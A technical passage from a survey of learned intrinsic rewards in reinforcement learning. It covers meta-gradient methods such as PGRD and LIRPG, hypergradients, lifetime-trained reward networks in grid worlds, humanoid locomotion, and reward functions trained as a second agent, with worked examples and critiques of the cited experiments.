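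θ′ = 0 + 1 × 0.25 × 0 = 0

dθ′/dη = 1 × 0.25 = 0.25

dJ_ex/dθ′ = 0.25

dJ_ex/dη = 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

The policy did not change because both actions had a reward of 0. The meta-gradient is still positive, so the outer loop raises the reward for A. A direct check gives nearly the same figure. With η = 1, the update would have produced θ′ = 0.25 and raised the probability of A by 0.062, from 0.5 to 0.562.

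The meta-gradient is much smaller when the policy has settled on the wrong action. At θ = −4, the agent picks A less than 2% of the time, the slope of σ is about 0.018, and the meta-gradient is about 0.0003, which is 200 times smaller. A real agent also has to estimate the extrinsic gradient from sampled episodes, and the estimate is zero if none of them contains extrinsic reward. In the six-cell corridor, a policy-gradient learner could not start learning the bonus until it reached the food by chance.

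### A forerunner for planning agents

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) used gradients to improve a reward during a single agent's lifetime. The agent stores no policy. At each step, it uses a model of the environment to plan d steps ahead, computes a value Q for every action, and picks actions with higher values more often. Its reward is a weighted sum η · φ(s, a) of features φ, so changing the weights η changes the planned values and therefore the behaviour. The algorithm, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), adjusts only these weights.

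The derivative of a planned value follows the same recursion as planning itself:

∇_η Q_d(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇_η Q_{d−1}(s′, b)

Here T is the model's probability of the next state s′, the sum runs over next states, and b is the best action in s′. The derivative is therefore the discounted sum of the features the agent expects to encounter when following its plan. PGRD uses it to calculate how η affects the action probabilities, then adjusts η to make actions followed by extrinsic reward more likely. Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, if the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. In their experiments, PGRD improved the rewards of agents that planned too few steps ahead or used an inaccurate model.

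The theory behind PGRD also shows how a learned reward can encode a policy. At planning depth 0, the value of an action is just its reward, so η is a set of action preferences and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method. With deeper planning, a reward that has a separate entry for every observation and action can still produce any policy, however bad the agent's model is. Such a reward may encode only one agent's policy, in which case there is little reason to expect it to help an agent with different controls.

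### LIRPG

PGRD needs an agent that plans with a model. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh derived a version for agents that learn a policy directly. Their algorithm, LIRPG, starts with random policy parameters and random reward parameters, then repeats three steps:

1. The agent collects experience with its current policy.
2. It updates the policy by policy gradient on the extrinsic reward plus λ times the learned reward, where λ is a small fixed weight.
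3. It updates the reward by the meta-gradient of the extrinsic return alone.

For an action aₜ in state sₜ, the effect of the reward on the policy update is

dθ′/dη = αλ Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ) ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps i from t to the end of the episode. The extrinsic reward has dropped out because it does not depend on η. Multiplying this by the extrinsic gradient compares two directions in the space of policies. One makes aₜ more likely, and the other earns more extrinsic reward. When they agree, the outer loop raises the learned rewards that followed aₜ, and when they conflict it lowers them.

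In principle, the outer step needs fresh episodes from the updated policy. LIRPG instead reuses the episodes collected before the update and weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one to correct for the mismatch, so it needs no more experience than ordinary training.

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C, a standard actor-critic learner, on 15 Atari games. A convolutional network took the screen as input and produced a learned reward between −1 and 1 for each action. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues report that LIRPG beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and that the gain relative to human scores was more than ten per cent on nine of them. LIRPG also beat a version of A2C that received a constant bonus for staying alive on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. The published version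 adds a comparison with a bonus for rarely seen screens, which LIRPG also outperformed.

The comparison with plain A2C somewhat favours LIRPG, because the researchers tried six values of λ and four of another setting and plotted the best result for each game, while A2C kept its default settings. They tuned the staying-alive bonus on only two games.

Zheng and colleagues did not tune LIRPG for each task in the MuJoCo experiments. They used five simulated bodies and made the extrinsic reward sparser by accumulating it and delivering it every 20 steps. The learner was PPO, with ten runs of a million steps. LIRPG improved performance on four bodies and reduced it on the ant. A staying-alive bonus, tuned separately for each body, matched LIRPG on the half-cheetah and did worse than LIRPG on the other four.

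In a further test, the policy received only the learned reward, while the outer loop still used the extrinsic one. The policy performed about as well as with both rewards on three of the five bodies, worse on the hopper and better on the half-cheetah. The learned reward could therefore teach a complicated movement by itself. But it kept changing during training to suit the current policy, so this experiment did not test relearning.

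Zheng and colleagues also examined the rewards at the end of good Atari runs. The reward for a given action varied from state to state, so the network had learned more than a fixed reward for each action. The agent also chose actions with higher average rewards more often. Both a useful general reward and one that merely copied the policy's existing choices would show this pattern, and the study did not run a relearning test, which could distinguish them. LIRPG learns the reward and the policy together on one task in one lifetime, and transfers nothing to another learner. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues later extended meta-gradients to rewards learned across many lifetimes. The same derivative can also train a separate reward for each option in a hierarchical agent.

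### What a single step leaves out

LIRPG asks how the reward affects the next policy, but a reward also affects all the later ones. Stadie, Zhang and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, wrote out the missing terms. If the same reward guides many updates, its total effect on the policy builds up according to

dθₖ₊₁/dη = (I + αHₖ) dθₖ/dη + αMₖ

Here I is the identity matrix. Mₖ contains the mixed derivatives of J_in with respect to θ and η, and represents the reward's direct effect on update k. Hₖ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J_in with respect to θ, through which earlier updates affect update k. LIRPG keeps only the term αMₖ.

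Differentiating through only one policy update favours rewards that improve the extrinsic return soon. An exploration bonus often lowers that return at first and raises it much later, so a one-step meta-gradient will tend to remove the bonus. In the version of Boxes where food appeared only halfway through the agent's life, LIRPG would have had no early signal that opening boxes was worth practising.

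Keeping more terms takes more memory and computation. Differentiating through 100 updates requires storing the intermediate results of all 100 and multiplying by a Hessian at each one. For a policy with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Software can multiply by it without writing it out, but the calculation still takes time, and errors from sampled data accumulate over the updates.

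LIRPG also never finishes the inner problem of training a policy on a fixed reward, because it changes the reward after every policy update. The final reward is the last in a long series, each adjusted to the policy at the time, much like the evolving reward tables in the capture-the-flag agents.

Stadie and colleagues compared the problem to tuning a model's hyperparameters. The policy's parameters correspond to the model's weights, the learned reward to its hyperparameters, and the extrinsic return to its score on validation data. Using a method from hyperparameter tuning, they trained a function that predicts the best policy parameters for given reward parameters. The outer loop can then differentiate through this function instead of the learning process.

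In theory, this requires every weight in the policy to depend on the reward's parameters. In practice, Stadie and colleagues made only the scaling and shifting of the policy's final layer depend on them, so the gradient is approximate. They added noise to η during training, which taught the policy to respond to a range of nearby rewards. They also kept the total learned reward close to the total extrinsic reward over each stretch of experience. On the MuJoCo tasks they compared, the method finished ahead of both PPO and LIRPG over five runs, though on several tasks it was behind for the first half of training. Because the policy takes the reward's parameters as input, it is harder to separate what the reward has learned from what the policy has learned.

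### Differentiating at the solution

Implicit differentiation avoids the chain of updates in another way. Suppose the inner loop has found the best policy θ* for the current reward. At that point the gradient ∇_θ J_in is zero, and it must remain zero as η changes and θ* moves with it. Differentiating this condition gives

H (dθ*/dη) + M = 0, so dθ*/dη = −H⁻¹M

The result depends only on the solution, not on the steps taken to reach it. The resulting derivative of the outer objective is called a hypergradient.

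The two-action example needs an entropy bonus before this works. Without one, the best policy under ησ(θ) for any positive η is to choose A with certainty, which would require an infinite θ. A bonus of weight τ rewards the policy for randomness and makes the best θ finite, at θ* = η/τ. At η = 0 and τ = 1, dθ*/dη = 1 and the hypergradient is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, four times the one-step value of 0.0625. Differentiating through two updates gives 0.109, and through ten updates 0.236.

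In this example all the values have the same sign, so truncation would only slow the outer loop. Larger problems are harder because implicit differentiation needs the inverse Hessian and a converged policy. If several policies are equally good, θ* may also jump between them when the reward changes slightly.

Much of the recent theory removes the Hessian by using the entropy bonus again. With this bonus, the best possible policy has a known form, the Boltzmann policy:

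π*(a | s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / τ )

Here Q* is the value of taking action a in state s, and V* is the value of the state. The derivative of log π* with respect to η is therefore (∇_η Q* − ∇_η V*)/τ. The derivatives of Q* and V* follow the recursion that Sorg and colleagues used for their planner, so an agent can learn them the same way it learns ordinary values, using the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. In the two-action example, this method also gives 0.25.

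*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* extends the approach to continuous states and actions. Its algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻² samples to reach accuracy ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best previous result for continuous spaces, by Gaur and others in 2025, was ε⁻³. With the new algorithm, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 100 times as many samples, instead of 1,000 times. The earlier analysis assumed the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the outer objective has no flat spots except at its best value. The new analysis does not need that assumption, and it does not require the inner problem to have a single best policy.

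The method still assumes that the policy network can closely approximate the Boltzmann policy, both in its action probabilities and in how they respond to the reward. Any gap between the two leaves an error in the hypergradient that more samples cannot remove. The inner loop must also get close to its optimum before each outer step. The method replaces the Hessian with a value estimate for every reward parameter, which could itself require a lot of computation for a large reward network. Because the outer problem is not convex, the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is small, which may be far from the best reward.

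Following an exact hypergradient can still lead to a poor solution. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which the outer level changes the environment and has to infer the inner agent's reward from its behaviour. The paper compares its estimated hypergradient with one computed from the true reward. In problems where small changes had sharp effects, the true hypergradient sometimes became very large and the search got stuck in a local optimum. The estimate stayed smaller because it discards poorly determined directions, and this helped the search avoid some of these local optima.

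### Teaching a humanoid robot to walk

Applications mostly use simpler gradients than the theory recommends. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for the Unitree G1, a 1.32-metre humanoid robot with 29 joints. Like LIRPG, their method differentiates through one policy update. The reward network receives the full simulated state, including a map of the ground around the robot, while the policy receives only its commands, its previous action and measurements from the robot's own sensors. Several of the same researchers published a related paper, *Discovery of the reward function for embodied reinforcement learning agents*, in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

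The outer objective is the return under a hand-written reward, minus a penalty when the learned reward and the hand-written one disagree about which actions are better than average. The hand-written reward is a weighted sum of terms for speed, balance, smoothness, joint safety and gait, so the designers still had to do most of the usual work of writing a reward. In Lu and colleagues' simplified form, the meta-gradient also pushes the learned reward to favour the actions that the hand-written reward favours. Their derivation assumes a finite set of actions, but the robot's policy sets 29 continuous joint positions.

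On four MuJoCo tasks, with both PPO and SAC as learners, the method learned faster and reached higher returns than the original rewards over five runs. It also beat the method of Stadie and colleagues. The researchers then trained the G1 on flat ground in 4,096 parallel simulations. They varied the initial strength of the penalty, which fell during training:

| Initial penalty weight | Return after 1,000 steps | Best return |
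|---|---|---|
| 20 | 103.6 | 123.6 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 122.3 |
| 5 | 47.1 | 124.0 |

The final result hardly depended on the penalty, but agents learned much faster when the learned reward had to stay close to the hand-written one. Some of the early gain in speed therefore seems to come from the designers' knowledge.

The new policy used 12.2% less energy than a policy trained on the hand-written reward by a measure based on joint torques, and 12.5% less by one that also counts movement. It walked without falling in all simulated trials and in 90% of trials on the real robot. The real-world trials included a rubber floor, scattered rubbish and crawl pads. Lu and colleagues blame the remaining falls on hardware. They give no real-world success rate for the hand-written reward, so it is unclear how much the learned reward contributed to the 90%.

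Lu and colleagues transferred only the policy from the simulator to the robot. They say the reward contains knowledge about walking that could transfer to other bodies and tasks, but they did not test relearning with it on the G1 or on a different robot.

### Rewards for generative models

The same two loops can train models that generate data. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dataset of good examples with no rewards. The inner loop trains a model by policy gradient to maximize a learned reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. The outer loop changes the reward so that the trained model assigns a high probability to those examples.

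For data with Gaussian noise, they solved both loops exactly. In one dimension, let the reward for an output ŷ be −U(ŷ − y)², where y is the true value and U sets the size of the penalty. The inner loop then produces a model with variance λ/(2U). The real data are most probable when this equals their own variance Σ, so the best penalty is

U* = λ/(2Σ)

The reward should therefore penalize errors less when the data are noisier. With λ = 1, an error of 2 lowers the reward by 2 if the data have variance 1, but by only 0.5 if they have variance 4.

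Benechehab and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic data, using a neural network as the model. The network trained by policy gradient with the optimal reward assigned about as much probability to held-out data as one trained directly by maximum likelihood, and it reached the correct mean and variance sooner. For cases without a formula, they used implicit differentiation, which they applied to classifying tabular data and learning models of an environment.

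In this setting, unlike in Atari or robotics, a designer can optimise the outer objective directly, since maximum likelihood is the standard way to train such models. The learned reward is therefore worthwhile only if reinforcement learning has some other advantage. Benechehab and colleagues cite studies of language models in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of earlier knowledge than supervised training did, but their synthetic experiment did not measure forgetting.

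## Rewards trained over an agent's whole lifetime

LIRPG adapts its reward to a single policy as that policy improves, so the reward never has to train a new policy from scratch. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues instead trained a reward across many lifetimes, passing only its parameters η from one lifetime to the next. Singh and colleagues had already searched for simple rewards this way, but a neural network trained by meta-gradients can represent far more complicated ones.

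### A reward function with a memory

The reward in this method depends on everything that has happened to the agent since its lifetime began. Its input is the history

τₜ = (s₀, a₀, r₁, d₁, s₁, …, rₜ, dₜ, sₜ)

where s stands for states, a for actions and r for extrinsic rewards, and each d records whether an episode has just ended. An LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, processes the history one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. At each step, the network outputs a single number, which is the learned reward for arriving in state sₜ.

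The reward network's memory lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. The policy has no memory apart from its weights, and it trains only on the learned reward. If the agent finds a hidden goal in its third episode, the reward network can store the location and, from the fourth episode on, reward only the steps that lead there.

Freezing such a reward fixes the network's weights, but the reward for a given state still changes during a lifetime as the network's memory fills. The network also needs the extrinsic reward as an input, so a new learner can use the network only where that reward is measured.

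### Why the outer loop scores the whole lifetime

Random ABC, one of the paper's four test worlds, shows why the outer objective matters. The agent moves around a room of 5 × 5 cells containing three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps, and each lifetime has 50 episodes. At the start of a lifetime, A gets a random value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for the rest of the lifetime.

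The average reward is 0 for A and 0.25 for C, so an outer loop that scored each episode separately would favour C. An agent that always goes to C collects 12.5 in an average lifetime. An agent that tries each once and then keeps to the better one receives about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes, for a total of about 19. The first visit to A helps only in later episodes, and the lifetime return includes that benefit.

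### A short gradient and a long prediction

The exact meta-gradient of the lifetime return passes back through every policy update. In Random ABC, where the policy updates every four steps, a lifetime can include 125 updates. In Key-Box, the largest world, it can include more than 31,000. Zheng and colleagues therefore differentiate through only five updates at a time. In Key-Box, five updates cover 80 steps, which is less than one full-length episode. Without some addition, the truncated gradient would miss any benefits that exploration brings in later episodes.

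A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, supplies this information. It receives the same history as the reward network and predicts how much extrinsic reward the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime. The outer loop uses the actual rewards from the next n steps and fills in the rest with the prediction:

G_life ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(τₜ₊ₙ)

V learns by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the estimated return. In Random ABC, agents that have tried A earn more reward later, so V learns to predict a higher return after a visit to A. The visit then raises the estimated return immediately, and the outer loop can credit the learned reward that led the agent to A.

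The value function accounts for the later benefits of an action, but the truncated gradient still ignores a reward's influence on actions more than five updates after it. The outer discount factor of 0.99 per step also limits the method's horizon. An extrinsic reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. This horizon spans many episodes in Random ABC, but possibly only a few in a world where an unsuccessful episode lasts 100 steps.

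The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a task and a random policy, and clear the memories of the reward and value networks.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps and update its policy by policy gradient on the learned reward. Do this five times.
3. Update η with the meta-gradient through those five updates, and update the value function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same agent until its lifetime ends, then return to step 1 with the current η and value function.

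Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, averaged their meta-gradients, and updated η 200,000 times. With the published settings, learning the reward for Random ABC took about 256 million steps, or at least half a million lifetimes. This is not a practical way to solve the task, since a person can state the best strategy for that room in one sentence. The experiment instead tests what a learned reward can capture.

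### Four grid worlds

After training each reward, Zheng and colleagues ran a relearning test on tasks drawn from the same distribution as before and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| World | Episodes per lifetime | Maximum steps per episode | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | The position of a hidden goal |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | The values of three objects |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | The values of three boxes, and all positions |
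| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | The values of A and C, which swap every 250 episodes |

The comparison agents trained on the extrinsic reward, either alone or with a hand-designed exploration bonus. One bonus rewarded visits to rarely visited states, and another, ICM, rewarded events that the agent's own model predicted badly. None of these agents received any information from earlier lifetimes, so comparing against them shows how much prior experience helps in these worlds, but not whether a reward is the best way to store it.

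In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four connected rooms and looks for an invisible goal, which can be in any cell and stays there for the whole lifetime. Agents with the learned reward did better than those with the extrinsic reward or the bonus for rare states. The learned reward was high for unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going straight back there. This makes sense because every training lifetime had exactly one goal. The two hand-designed bonuses also led agents to explore, but they kept rewarding exploration after the agent found the goal.

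In Random ABC, the learned reward produced behaviour close to that of a hand-written strategy, which visits A, then C, then always the better of the two. Zheng and colleagues looked at a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode, the path to A had the highest total learned reward. In the second, the path with the highest total led to C if the agent had already visited A, and to A if it had visited C. By the third episode, the path to A had the highest total in both cases. Paths to B had negative rewards throughout.

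Key-Box adds a key, worth nothing in itself, that the agent must collect before it can open any of three boxes. The key, the boxes and the agent start each episode in random places, which makes more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. With the learned reward, new agents learned to fetch the key and explored the boxes almost as well as possible. The learned reward could store the need for a key because it was the same in every lifetime, but each agent had to discover the values of the boxes, which changed between lifetimes.

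Non-stationary ABC tests whether a learned reward can prepare an agent for a change. One of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes. B is always worth −0.5. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for the agent's usual choice turned negative, although the extrinsic reward for that choice was still 1. This made the policy more random, and the agent recovered quickly after the swap, while the comparison agents took longer.

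This works because a policy-gradient learner changes very slowly once it has settled on one action, as in the two-action example. Weakening the agent's preference for that action before a swap slightly reduces extrinsic reward but lets the agent learn much faster afterward. The network could time this only because the swaps came at regular intervals.

### Removing the memory or the lifetime objective

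Zheng and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by training some rewards that depended only on the current step, and others whose outer loop scored single episodes instead of whole lifetimes. Memory of earlier steps was crucial in all four worlds. Without it, the reward cannot depend on which rooms the agent has searched or what A turned out to be worth.

The lifetime objective helped in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box, where an agent may have to accept a bad episode to learn something useful for later ones. Empty Rooms was an exception, probably because searching for the goal can earn a reward within the same episode.

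Zheng and colleagues call the lifetime value estimates crucial for connecting events across episodes. Their ablation supports this only indirectly, because it changes the objective and the value function together. It also keeps the five-update window fixed, so it is unclear how much a longer window would have helped.

### New actions and a new learning algorithm

The transfer tests all used Random ABC. Zheng and colleagues kept the trained reward network and changed the learner. One test reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. Another added four diagonal moves, and the third replaced the actor-critic learner with Q-learning. In each test, a new agent learned from scratch, and the learned reward was still useful.

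They explain the first two results by saying that the reward, like the bonus in the six-cell corridor, depends on changes of state and not on the actions that caused them. But the history, as formally defined in the paper, includes the agent's actions, so this explanation holds only if the trained network makes no real use of those actions.

The test with reversed controls is easier to pass than it looks. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, show that ordinary gradient-based learning does not depend on the order of a network's outputs. When the starting weights are random and independent, no output starts with a special role, and the same update rule applies to all of them. A new agent with reversed controls therefore faces, on average, the same learning problem. Any reward that ignores actions will pass this test,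 even if it is poor in other ways.

The other two tests reveal more about the reward. Diagonal moves create state changes that never occurred in training and shorten the paths to the objects. Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly, so it responds differently to the same rewards. The Q-learning test is the paper's best evidence that the reward works for learners other than the one used to produce it, though it covers only one other algorithm in one small room.

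The summary of Zheng's (2022) doctoral thesis describes these results as generalisation to different algorithms and to "changes in the environment dynamics". The tests changed the dynamics only by changing the agent's actions, and did not include new walls, slippery floors or objects that behave differently.

### The comparison with RL² and MAML

The same prior experience could also be used to train a policy. Zheng and colleagues compared their reward with two well-known methods that do this, RL² and MAML. RL² trains a recurrent policy that receives past observations, actions and rewards. At test time its weights stay fixed, and it adapts by updating its memory. MAML trains starting weights that a few ordinary gradient steps can turn into a good policy for a new task.

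With the original controls, RL² performed better than the learned reward. Both RL² and MAML did well from the first episodes, because they started with policies that could already move around the grid and reach the objects. An agent with the learned reward started with random movements and had to learn these skills. It eventually did about as well as RL², and it outperformed MAML.

Both policy-transfer methods did poorly when the controls in Random ABC were reversed, because their training had tied each output to a direction of movement that was now wrong. Zheng and colleagues could not apply either method to the other two tests, since the old policies had no outputs for diagonal moves and could not be used with a different learning algorithm.

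| Condition | Learned reward | RL² | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls | Slow start, final result close to RL² | Best overall | Good start, then behind the learned reward |
| Reversed controls | Still useful | Poor | Poor |
| Added diagonal moves | Still useful | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Q-learning agent | Still useful | Not applicable | Not applicable |

RL² was trained with only one set of controls, so its training gave it no practice in identifying new ones. Its failure also depends on the design of its network. Kirsch and colleagues built an alternative, SymLA, which replaces each weight in the policy with a small recurrent network. All the small networks share the same parameters, so none of them can specialise in a particular button. On three standard control tasks, SymLA matched an agent of the RL² type under ordinary conditions. When the researchers shuffled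 the observations and actions, SymLA still performed well while the other agent failed. However, SymLA is 256 times slower when it has as many small networks as the other agent has weights.

A recurrent policy can therefore keep working after its controls change, even without a learned reward. But more varied training data is not always enough. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to continue the learning histories of other agents. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) reports that training this network on shuffled actions did not improve its results on new action sets in a simple grid world.

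### "What" to do and "how" to do it

Zheng and colleagues interpret their results by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A reward captures "what" the agent should strive to do, and a policy captures "how" to behave. Knowledge stored in a reward affects behaviour more slowly, because the agent must first learn from it. They say the best place to store knowledge probably depends on the task, and do not argue that rewards are better in general.

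The distinction fits Random ABC and Key-Box well, but some of what the learned rewards encode is harder to classify. The negative reward before a swap in Non-stationary ABC is closer to advice on how to learn than to a goal. The agent should still seek the object worth 1, and the penalty is there because this kind of learner is slow to abandon a habit. An agent that adapts faster might only lose reward by following the advice. The transfer tests did not examine this case because they used Random ABC. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already shown with PGRD that a reward can encode one agent's policy completely, so storing knowledge in a reward does not by itself make that knowledge general.

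"What" knowledge can also become wrong. B was never worth more than 0 in training, and the learned reward steered agents away from it. If B became the best object in a new set of tasks, agents with this reward would rarely visit it and might never discover the change. Kirsch and colleagues observed a similar failure in an RL²-type policy that had learned in a grid world that hearts are good and traps are bad. When they swapped the two values, the policy kept collecting hearts and lost points. Zheng and colleagues ran no comparable test of their rewards. All of their test tasks came from the training distribution, in grids small enough for the learned reward to capture nearly everything that could happen.

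### Extensions up to 2026

As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the four grid-world experiments. Later studies have adapted parts of the method or tested related claims, with mixed results.

The closest extension is *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Faster Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Miuccio, Riolo and colleagues, 2023), which simulated two devices that send data to a base station over a shared wireless channel. If both transmit at once, neither message gets through. Each device had its own policy and its own LSTM reward network, whose output it added to the shared extrinsic reward. The policies updated after every episode of 32 steps, and the reward networks after every lifetime of 250 episodes.

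When each device had one message to send, the learned rewards made no difference. With two messages each, training took about 20,000 episodes, 75% fewer than with the extrinsic reward alone, and the highest delivery rate was 81%, about 4% better. However, the policies did not restart between lifetimes, so the study did not test whether the rewards could teach a new learner. At 250 episodes per lifetime, the reward networks also changed only about 80 times before training converged. Some of the gain could come from adding any varied signal to each device's reward. A control with random, untrained reward networks would have tested this.

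*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) provides more direct evidence on new learners. It reports experiments that used learned reward networks to train agents with different learning rates and other settings, and then entirely different kinds of agents. Most tasks had 100 runs per condition, with ten agents trained on each of ten reward networks. The rewards still worked well when settings changed, and could also train the new kinds of agents efficiently. But on two simple tasks, Cliff Walking and CartPole, some versions of the rewards first led agents to a good policy and then made it worse as training continued. A single successful transfer of a reward to Q-learning therefore does not show that such transfer is reliable, and a test that stops early could miss this decline.

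Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, kept the lifetime objective but used the network only to weight a curiosity reward, which comes from a hand-designed method, BYOL-Explore. At every step, a recurrent network sets the weight λ between 0 and 1, and the agent trains on the extrinsic reward plus λ times the curiosity reward. Ziki scored each network by the total extrinsic reward an agent collected during training, and improved the networks with an evolution strategy, a black-box method that avoids the truncated gradient.

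Ziki trained the network on two grid tasks, unlocking a door and crossing an empty room, then tested it on new agents in two other kinds of task. In one, the agent had to unlock a door and walk to a goal, in grids of four sizes. In the other, it had to unlock a door and pick up an object behind it. On every test task, agents with the learned weighting finished with higher extrinsic returns than agents with curiosity rewards of fixed weight. Unlike in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the test tasks were outside the training set, although they shared its keys, doors and controls. The learned rule for when to be curious transferred to these tasks, but the curiosity reward itself was hand-designed. The network also received the agent's actions as input, so the argument about reversed controls does not automatically apply to it.

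Other researchers have simplified the dependence on time. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolution to find how the weights on several reward components should change as the agent develops, without specifying in advance which component should come first. The memory in Metoyer's reward lasts only one episode, because each of its four internal "needs" returns to the same starting level when a new episode begins. Unlike the Empty Rooms reward, it therefore cannot record what the agent found in earlier episodes. For robot tasks, where lifetimes are longer and states are continuous, researchers have mostly turned to other training methods, such as Pappalardo and colleagues' method for learning rewards without meta-gradients.

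## Treating the reward function as a second learning agent

To compute a meta-gradient, the outer loop must differentiate through the learner's updates, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. PPO, the usual learner for simulated robots, reuses each batch of experience for many small gradient steps. In the main experiments below, a learner takes 2,048 gradient steps in a lifetime of only 6,000 actions.

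The alternative is to treat the reward function as an agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives to the learner, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the learner's extrinsic return. The learner and its update rule become part of this second agent's environment. Reinforcement learning does not require differentiating the environment, so the outer loop can treat the policy updates as a black box.

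| | Inner agent | Outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The current state of the task | The inner agent's experience so far |
| Action | A movement | A reward for the inner agent |
| Goal | More learned reward | More extrinsic reward for the inner agent |
| Environment | The task | The task and the inner agent, including its update rule |

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) describes an earlier design in which a "Shaper" chooses extra rewards for a "Controller" while both learn the same task. The paper proves that these rewards leave the Controller's best policy unchanged. ReLara, a similar method from 2024, has no such guarantee. Bahrpeyma notes that it learned faster and more stably in experiments, but that no theorem shows that the two agents converge. Convergence is a concern because each agent's environment keeps changing as the other learns.

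Pappalardo and colleagues' method, first posted in July 2024, reduces this problem by starting a new inner agent in every lifetime. Each inner agent uses the same update rule, so the outer agent faces the same kind of problem each time.

### The price of ignoring the derivative

The outer agent draws each reward r̂ₜ from a normal distribution. A network with parameters η sets the distribution's mean and standard deviation from the experience so far, hₜ. The outer loop then changes η in the direction

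Σ Aₜ ∇_η log p_η(r̂ₜ | hₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps of a lifetime. The advantage Aₜ measures how much more extrinsic reward followed than the outer agent had predicted. If a higher reward than usual for some step led to a better learner, the network becomes more likely to give a high reward in that situation. The formula contains only first derivatives of the reward network's own output.

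The two-action example used earlier for meta-gradients shows how noisy this estimate can be. In that example, only action A gives a reward, the policy starts by choosing A and B equally often, and the true meta-gradient is 0.0625. If the outer loop evaluates each updated policy with a single episode, the meta-gradient estimate is either 0.125 or 0 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.0625, equal to the true value.

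A black-box outer loop instead draws the reward for A at random, here with a standard deviation of 0.2, and checks whether the updated policy chose A. Even after subtracting the average score of 0.5, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.5, or 40 times the true value. It must average about 1,600 lifetimes to be as accurate as the meta-gradient is after one. Raising the standard deviation of the rewards to 1 reduces this to fewer than 70 lifetimes, but the learner then has to train on much noisier rewards.

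The example favours the meta-gradient because its single update is easy to differentiate exactly. The black-box calculation has the same form whether the learner takes one gradient step or 2,048. It also works with learners whose updates have no useful derivative, so researchers can choose the inner algorithm freely.

It is still unclear which method is better in practice. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "a severe lack of comparison" between ways of learning such algorithms. Pappalardo and colleagues did not compare their method with meta-gradients and list this as future work.

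### A recurrent network that gives out rewards

Pappalardo and colleagues' reward network is an LSTM with 128 units that processes the learner's experience one step at a time, so it can use earlier steps but not later ones from the same batch. The researchers suggest adding the later steps, since the learner updates its policy only after the batch is complete. An arctangent function keeps the mean reward between about −1.57 and 1.57. The standard deviation starts at 0.2, and a small entropy bonus slows its decline, so the outer agent keeps trying slightly different rewards.

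The inner learner is a PPO agent with a small policy network. It acts for 2,000 steps, updates its policy, acts for another 2,000 steps and updates again. It then acts for the last 2,000 steps of its lifetime to test the resulting policy. The learner therefore learns from 4,000 steps, or eight episodes at the usual length of 500 steps.

PPO also trains the reward network, but rewards affect the learner's behaviour only after a delay. A reward given at step 300 cannot change that behaviour before the update at step 2,000. The outer loop therefore evaluates that reward using only the extrinsic reward that the learner collects after the update. It discounts this later extrinsic reward by 0.9 per episode, so success one episode later keeps 90% of its value, far more than under the per-step discount in Zheng and colleagues' grid worlds.

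The network can carry information from one episode to the next, but backpropagation through its LSTM stops after 400 steps, which is less than one episode. The network therefore receives no direct gradient for storing information that becomes useful more than 400 steps later.

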